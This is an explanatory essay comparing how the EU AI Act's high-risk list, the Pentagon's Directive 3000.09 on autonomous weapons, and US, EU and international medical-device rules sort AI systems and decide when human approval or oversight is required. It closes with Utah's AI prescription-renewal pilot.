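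### What human review the class requires

The version with the score is high-risk, so before sale its provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements and issue a declaration of conformity. A person approves the system on the provider's behalf by signing the declaration, which gives their name and function. For most Annex III uses, the provider also does the assessment itself, checking its own quality management, technical documents and development process. Within Annex III, the EU currently provides for outside assessors only in biometrics.

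Once the university starts using the tool, Article 14 requires that its staff be able to oversee it, which includes understanding the tool's limits and interpreting its scores. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify steps for the university to take, or both.

If the university rejected 4,000 applicants overnight based on their scores, the lack of individual approvals would not in itself breach Article 14, as long as a competent person could have overridden any score or stopped the process. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the Act leaves in force, might still prevent it, because it separately restricts some decisions made without human involvement.

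Article 14(5) is the only provision for high-risk systems that requires people to approve an action. Two people must confirm a remote biometric match, and the system's logs must identify them.

The rule that two people must confirm a result applies to only some biometric systems. It doesn't cover emotion recognition, which is on the same list. It also doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport, because the gate only confirms a claimed identity. If the gate also searches for the face in a criminal database, the Commission considers it remote biometric identification, and the two-person rule applies unless EU or national law has lifted it for border control. When police use live face recognition in public places, Article 5 also prohibits basing any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

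### How the list can change, and when it takes effect

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, but only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as this doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

Article 7 gives eleven criteria for judging the risk of a possible addition to the list, and they include most of the tests for high stakes discussed earlier. The Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can easily reverse the outcome. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a wrongful rejection that infringed an applicant's rights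 would not qualify even if the university could admit the applicant a year later.

One of the criteria is whether a person can override the system's decision. Human involvement can therefore influence whether the Commission lists a use, even though, on the Commission's reading, human involvement cannot take an individual product's use off the list. These positions are compatible because the Commission can look at how well human review works across a whole field, while a provider classifying its own product is predicting what its customers will do.

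The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes. Creating a ninth area requires an amendment to the Act. Article 112 provides for regular reviews that can lead to such proposals, and requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels and deciding on new entries, including new areas. The Commission has a similar power over the four exceptions. It may add or modify conditions if there is reliable evidence that listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if the evidence shows that doing so is necessary to maintain protection.

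The 2026 amendment did not change Annex III but delayed its effect. The classification rules and the resulting duties apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to systems covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards, which matter to companies because a system built to them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

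Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts its first copy of a CV-sorting tool on the EU market in November 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply to that tool unless its design changes significantly after the December date. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers could in principle use an unchanged tool indefinitely. Most vendors update their software often, so whether the duties apply may depend on which updates count as significant.

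### Is a list the right tool?

The main advantage of a list is that a company can check its product against 25 entries before it writes any code, and the classification is the same throughout the EU. If every provider had to estimate the risk of its own product, there would be more disagreement, and the estimates would come from the companies with the most to gain from low ones. A list leaves providers less to decide, but it doesn't remove that problem entirely, since they still decide whether an exception fits.

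The list also has a democratic justification. A directly elected parliament and the ministers of national governments adopted it, and they could consider harms that a company has little reason to count. The legislators listed admissions to protect every applicant, including those who will never know that a score led to their rejection.

However, a list of uses cannot distinguish between good and bad ways of using the same product. Two universities might buy the same scoring tool. At the first, officers read every application and look at the score only at the end, to catch files they may have judged too quickly. The second automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60. The second practice is much more dangerous, but the Act puts the tool in the same class at both universities, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve rejections at either. The Act does require oversight to suit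 the context of use, so the second university should have to do more, but it does not specify what.

Some of the distinctions between uses are also hard to justify by the size of the harm. Targeting advertisements for a two-week fruit-picking job is on the list, but ranking prospective tenants for a private landlord is not, unless the tool evaluates their creditworthiness or otherwise fits an entry. Losing a home usually matters more than missing an advertisement. Under the draft guidelines, scoring a woman's credit for a personal loan is high-risk, but assessing her personally as the backer of a loan to her company is not, because the company is the main beneficiary. She could still lose just as much money if the company fails.

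These errors differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to correct. If the list includes a fairly harmless use, the provider has extra paperwork, but nobody has to approve each decision. The list's imprecision would matter much more if every entry required action approval, because someone would then have to sign off each targeted job advertisement. If the list omits a harmful use, the provider has no high-risk duties under Annex III. The Commission could probably add tenant ranking under essential private services, but it would first have to show that the risk matches that of the uses already listed. It would then have to wait at least three months for possible objections, unless Parliament and the Council both agreed sooner not to object.

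## How the Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by autonomy

The EU's Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Unlike the Act, the main American rule for weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, sorts them by what the operator still does after switching them on, regardless of how destructive they are. A guided bomb that destroys a whole building gets no senior review under the directive if an operator chose the building. A small drone that picks out a single truck by itself may need approval from several of the department's most senior officials.

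### Three definitions

The current directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself once switched on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

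The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these definitions to the popular phrases human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. This makes them look like three separate classes, but under the directive a supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon. Being able to stop a weapon gives a human oversight, but the weapon falls outside the autonomous class only if a human chooses its target, which is a form of sign-off.

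An operator can select a group of targets instead of choosing each one individually. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that may hit any tank in a column the operator selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to look for tanks of a certain model is autonomous, even if both carry the same sensor.

Semi-autonomous weapons may independently find and track potential targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer towards the target. "Fire and forget" missiles, and missiles that lock on after launch, also qualify as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the sensor will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends on how crews use them as well as how engineers built them.

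### Which weapons need senior review

The 2023 text includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The rules behind it come down to five steps.

1. Check that the directive covers the weapon. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.
2. Ask whether the military intends the weapon to select and engage targets by itself in any of its modes. If not, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs only the ordinary approvals for buying weapons.
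3. If so, look for an exemption. One covers supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. Another covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. The last covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.
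4. Check whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon. A modified version needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that they fall outside the old approval.
5. Otherwise, obtain senior approval before formal development and again before fielding.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. At each stage, the officials must verify seven points, including a legal review and, before fielding, evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

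Formal development starts fairly late in a project, so laboratory work and early field experiments don't need senior approval. Breaking Defense, a news outlet, reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that experimental stage. But the directive counts a prototype as fielded once troops use it in operations, so calling a weapon experimental doesn't exempt it from the second review.

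As in the EU, the organisation that wants the product usually makes the first judgement about its class, and the working group advises only when asked. The directive also calls for written records of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

Any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. The earlier version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to have the legal review done. A waiver now seems to remove only the senior officials' check on that review.

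### Approving a weapon without approving its attacks

Suppose the officials approve a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds, after examining its design, its tests and the training of its operators. Two years later, a commander launches forty of these drones over a stretch of coast. The directive doesn't require anyone in Washington to approve the launch, or anyone at all to approve an attack on a particular radar. The senior review is a system approval, and the officials who give it can't know which radars will be switched on that day or what will be near them.

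For individual attacks, the directive relies on a requirement that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the weapon will take and which are left to the operator. Whoever orders its use must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

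None of this requires a person to control the weapon by hand or confirm each target. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. A person could thus have to confirm each target in a crowded city, but only have to decide to switch the weapon on in an empty stretch of ocean.

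There are good reasons for this flexibility, since a rule strict enough for use in a city would make some defences at sea useless. But it also makes the standard hard to breach, because the directive sets no minimum level of judgment.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the directive does not require one.

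### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

A small change in how a military uses a weapon can determine whether the weapon needs senior review. The table shows how the directive's 2023 text applies to some simplified cases.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt |
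| The same gun defending an uncrewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt since 2023 |
| The same gun set to select people as targets | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches for a type of radar and attacks it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that pursues a vehicle the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve | Semi-autonomous, or not a weapon system | No |

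The ship's gun is an autonomous weapon, but missiles may arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot. Breaking Defense notes that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defences often have a fully automated mode for this situation. The exemption lets the military use such defences without senior review, although they can make fatal mistakes, as when Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

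The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. The operator and the weapon no longer have to be in the same place, and Breaking Defense points out that the weapon may still fire if the link between them fails. A supervised weapon must, by definition, be designed to let operators intervene, but that doesn't guarantee they can do so at a given moment.

The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles also omits the condition that the attack be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could therefore cover a lot. A supply robot with an automatic cannon might stray near enemy tanks, which count as equipment even with people inside, and open fire on them without anyone having obtained senior approval for the weapon.

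A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then crashes into it. According to CSIS, the Israeli Harpy can wait up to nine hours for signals that match its library of enemy radars. The Harpy is autonomous because a library of radar types is not a specific target group. It also doesn't defend anything nearby, so an American equivalent would need senior review. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s and shows that a weapon can be autonomous without modern AI.

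Newer drones are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. It seems to fit two definitions at once, because an autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets, while users of a semi-autonomous weapon *intend* it to engage only selected targets.

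The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also refers to intended modes, which suggests that a weapon's classification depends on how it is meant to be used. If so, a change in operating procedure could make the drone an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if its hardware and software stayed the same. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had obeyed. When a UN report in 2021 described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking retreating forces in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

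Just Security also describes a swarm of drones launched against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. The rule on completing attacks partly answers this, since the drones must stop or ask for input if they can't do what the commander intended. But it doesn't help much if the commander simply intended to destroy the tanks.

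### Software that recommends targets

Suppose an AI system uses satellite images, intercepted calls and drone video to produce a ranked list of 200 buildings to strike. An officer approves 180 of them, and crews fire ordinary guided missiles at those. The software has influenced every strike, partly by leaving other buildings off the list, but its use doesn't trigger senior review.

If software that suggests targets to an operator is part of a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition allows a weapon to identify potential targets and present them to an operator who makes the selection. If the software is separate from any weapon, the directive doesn't apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

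Armed forces already use such software on a large scale. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to NOTUS. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to ask AI how to strike a given target, and now also ask it what to strike and with which weapons.

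CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any software able to select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention. This would include software that people still tend to overlook because they look for autonomy in the drone or missile it commands. But it wouldn't cover the list of 200 buildings, because an officer still approves each strike.

Excluding software that lists targets from the definition of an autonomous weapon is reasonable if the officer uses their own judgment to choose the targets. If the officer approves whatever the software proposes, the arrangement is nearly autonomous in practice. The definition can't distinguish between these cases because it depends on whether an operator selected the target, and on paper the operator did so in both. How well people check recommendations under time pressure is therefore at least as important as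 which systems the definition covers.

### The critics and the drafters

Besides criticising the waivers, Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also notes that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, and so does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, or police and border agencies. The group wants national law and a treaty to prohibit weapons that select targets without "meaningful human control" and autonomous weapons that target people.

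Human Rights Watch also objects to the change in the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 directive defined it as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording ignores indirect harm to civilians. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems somewhat overstated, because the 2023 definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

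Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements for developing one. Several outside experts agreed, whether or not they liked the policy. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, said the revision spelled out how to carry out reviews, which the 2012 text had left vague. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

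This reply answers the criticism that the directive fails as a ban. It is less convincing on the undefined terms and the waivers, because a procedure that rules nothing out is only as strict as the people who run it, and outsiders can't see how they run it. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In 2023, an official declined to say whether any had gone through it since.

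CSIS argued in 2022 that the absence of attempts showed how demanding the review was. Alternatively, programmes may not have reached formal development, developers may have kept their weapons within the exemptions, or officials may have granted waivers. These explanations have very different implications for how well the boundary works, and the public record doesn't show which is right.

Congress now has more information than the public. The Pentagon must send it an annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in the defence law for fiscal 2026, also requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex.

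### Changes under way in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days and required a review every year afterwards. Previously, the department had to reissue, update or cancel the directive only once every ten years.

The memorandum gives few details of what should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI systems that are controllable and respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is oversight rather than sign-off.

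A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on American troops or allied civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel American forces. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by the weapons themselves. Horowitz, who was less worried, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

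The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive by early December, and it is unclear whether it has completed one, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

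Congress has been working on its own changes in the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. That version would write the senior review into law and create a database of failures and near misses. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Read literally, these requirements might rule out a drone like the Harpy if nobody could call it back after launch.

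The House committee's version is less detailed but addresses the list of 200 buildings more directly. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, including target development. The EU Act also considers whether a system materially influences a decision, so neither approach depends only on who gives the final approval. The Pentagon's guidelines would not necessarily require senior officials to approve such software. Neither version had become law when Liang wrote in the summer, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

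Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. The talks work by consensus, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so a single country can block an agreement. By 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, but the United States opposed negotiating new international law and argued for voluntary commitments. The prohibitions that Human Rights Watch wants would ban weapons that select people as targets, which the Pentagon's directive permits with senior approval or a waiver.

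### The rule on nuclear weapons

The Senate committee's bill has a much simpler rule for nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because the rule covers a single act, nobody has to decide whether a missile is semi-autonomous or whether an operator selected a specific target group.

Such a rule is practical because the act is extremely rare and easy to recognise, and because in the United States the decision belongs to the president. Requiring a person to make it takes almost no reviewer time, while a mistake could kill millions. The same rule would be far harder to apply to an ordinary air campaign, which can involve a thousand strikes in a day, many of them against targets that move or shoot back.

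Even a clear rule about one act leaves out the steps that lead up to it. A president might have only minutes to decide how to respond when software reports an attack. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The Senate committee's ban covers only the decision itself. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that ban.

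## How medical regulators sort software by severity and reliance

Unlike the Pentagon, medical regulators start from the harm a product could do. For software, many also consider how heavily care relies on the output. US law adds a test closer to the Pentagon's, because it leaves some software unregulated if a health professional can check its recommendations.

### Three device classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk.

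- **Class I** covers simple products such as tongue depressors. Manufacturers have to follow general rules on matters such as labelling, but most can start selling without an FDA review.
- **Class II** covers moderate risks and includes most AI software that reads scans. The manufacturer usually has to show before sale that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. It must also meet special requirements for that type of device, such as performance tests.
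- **Class III** covers products that sustain life or could cause serious injury, such as pacemakers. The manufacturer needs the FDA's approval, based on evidence about the product itself, usually from clinical trials.

Any approval here is a system approval.

These classes date from 1976, when devices were mostly physical objects that could injure a patient directly. Software usually causes harm through how people use its output, so a regulator also needs to know how they will use it.

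### The international matrix

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a framework that sorts medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision relies on the software. Its categories run from I, with the least potential impact on patients, to IV, with the greatest.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
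|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | IV | III | II |
| **Serious** | III | II | I |
| **Non-serious** | II | I | I |

The software's output "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next step, such as which patients a specialist sees first. It "informs" care if it adds to what a doctor knows without prompting immediate action.

A program that reads brain scans to determine whether a stroke comes from a blocked vessel or a bleed belongs in category IV. The condition is critical, since a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding, and doctors will act on the program's answer within minutes. If the program only moved suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, it would drop to category III. A program that suggests to a family doctor which type of allergy medicine might suit a patient with hay fever belongs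 in category I.

In the expected-loss test, the rows correspond to the loss *L*, and the columns roughly indicate whether a person could catch an error. The matrix omits *p*, the probability that the software is wrong, so a stroke program that is right 99% of the time gets the same category as one that is right 70% of the time. This omission matters less because regulators use such categories to decide how much evidence to demand, and the evidence should reveal the error rate.

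The framework is not law. The FDA refers developers to it, but the three US classes don't correspond to its four categories.

### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU's medical device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I.

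A notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products) must examine any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, medical AI that needs this assessment is high-risk. The stroke program would be in class III. The allergy program would probably be in class IIa, because even a suggestion about hay fever is information for a treatment decision. If both use AI, they will have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight, although they are at opposite corners of the IMDRF matrix.

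Rule 11 therefore gives little weight to how far a doctor relies on the software, and class I includes few products that influence treatment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would put more software in the lower classes. It also proposed moving medical devices to the second section of the AI Act's Annex I, where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery there but not medical devices. As of early December 2026, Parliament and the Council don't appear to have adopted the device proposal.

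### Four criteria for leaving regulation

In the United States, the allergy program may not count as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A product must meet all four criteria to qualify.

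1. **Input.** It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is to support health professionals or give them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
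4. **Independent review.** Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it for a decision about a patient.

The criterion on input does not depend on human review. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern, so a program that analyses the stream is a device however carefully a doctor checks its output. Software for patients and their families does not meet the criterion on recommendations, because only professionals count as reviewers.

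The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion on independent review by stating the product's purpose, users and inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and anything missing from the record. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient. A program that produced the same ranking but gave the doctor that information could be exempt.

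### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In January 2026, the FDA replaced its September 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. The earlier version required software to offer more than one option, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA still considers a product that gives one specific answer to be a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets all the other criteria. Because this is an enforcement decision, the agency could reverse it without a change in the law. The National Law Review points out that the agency hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

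The other change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the criterion on recommendations. Some critics objected that the statutory criteria don't mention time, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now bases the exclusion mainly on the criterion on independent review, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. Time pressure and automation bias are still part of the agency's analysis under that criterion, although JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the agency dropped them. Since a product has to meet every criterion, the move probably changes the result for few products, but it gives the exclusion a clearer basis in the statute.

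The guidance still doesn't define "time-critical", so developers have to infer its meaning from examples. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems can escape enforcement, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It is acceptable to estimate the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not during the operation. The examples don't settle the status of a program that warns of a heart attack within the next two weeks. The FDA also lists standard sets of orders for admitting patients to critical care as exempt if doctors can review their basis, even though such admissions are often urgent.

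### A sepsis alert and a single drug

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital program checks each patient's temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the combination suggests sepsis.

The program might meet the input criterion if it used only occasional measurements, but not if it analysed hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings, which the FDA treats as a pattern. It is a device either way, because the FDA says of a nearly identical example that the alarm is a specific diagnostic output that supports a time-critical decision. Adding a page of explanation wouldn't change this, because the nurse wouldn't have time to read it.

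Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics to a large language model, which replies with the name of one approved antibiotic. The FDA lists a similar example among the products it intends not to regulate. If the doctor also uploads a chest X-ray for the model to analyse, the product is a medical device.

Even without the X-ray, recommending a single antibiotic doesn't qualify for the FDA's tolerance if several would suit the infection. The developer of a general model can't know in advance which questions have only one appropriate answer. The model could list alternatives whenever they exist, but somebody would have to verify that it did so reliably.

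The model must also let the doctor review the basis for its answer. A language model can explain its answer and cite a guideline, but the explanation may not reflect how it chose the drug. The doctor can still check the guideline to find out whether the choice is sound, which seems to be what the criterion requires, but learns much less from reading the explanation alone. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2026) in July that the agency had not authorized any.

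### A possible check and an actual one

The exemption's weak point is that the developer has to design the product so that a doctor can review each recommendation, but nobody has to show that doctors do so. If a doctor sees 25 patients a day and gets one recommendation for each, spending three minutes properly reviewing the basis for each one would add 75 minutes to the day. The product is exempt whether or not a clinic provides that time.

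Automation bias can lead professionals to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the software did not flag, and urgency makes it worse. The FDA's guidance discusses this bias, but mainly as a reason to exclude urgent decisions. A doctor with plenty of time can also accept a wrong answer without checking it.

In the United States, the opportunity for human review can take a product out of device regulation altogether. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act take nearly the opposite approach, keeping a listed system in the high-risk class despite a promise of human review.

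The FDA's looser approach is meant to get useful products, especially AI, to market faster and into wider use, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). There is a good case for this. If a hospital goes without a helpful program for two years while the developer seeks clearance, patients may suffer from errors that the program would have caught. The old demand for several options could also force a developer to include an unsuitable drug when a patient's allergies rule out all but one.

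Critics can object that a single answer gives the doctor nothing to compare it with. This objection is fairly weak, because a busy doctor can also take the top item in a ranked list, which the FDA accepts. Critics can also object that an exempt product reaches patients without the FDA having seen any evidence that it works. That problem is more serious, but it comes from the 2016 law and would remain if the FDA restored its 2022 guidance.

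A partial remedy would be to measure how well doctors catch the software's mistakes. The FDA already says developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their product allows independent review. These tests could include some deliberately wrong recommendations and record how many the doctors notice.

### Diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

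The device analyses images, so it can't use the exemption for decision support, and no specialist has to approve its result. The FDA relied instead on a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary-care sites. The software identified about 87% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't. The FDA put it in class II, with special requirements for this type of device.

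A specialist sees the patients the software refers and will notice if a referral was wrong. If the software misses the disease, as it did in about 13% of cases in the trial, the disease may go undetected for a year. Even so, the FDA knew roughly how often this would happen before it allowed the device on the market. It has no such figure for exempt software that advises a doctor, because the law relies on the doctor to catch the errors.

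### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements under a programme for testing AI, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

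The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI then checks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. These terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases.

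| Phase | Patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase One requires sign-off. In the later phases, a doctor may discover a mistake only after the patient has started taking the pills. In every phase, the AI must refer complex cases to a doctor, and a patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor.

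No public document appears to show when the requirement for prior approval eased, and it may not have. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to automate renewals fully soon. The pilot was still in Phase One after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026, but the state could extend it once for up to another year.

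Accounts of the threshold also differ. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but the agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. A separate count for each category would help explain why Phase One lasted so long. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, but the AI completed fewer than 600.

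In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked state officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because otherwise the patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every refill decision. That was a fair answer, but it applies only during Phase One, and the pilot is designed to move beyond that phase.

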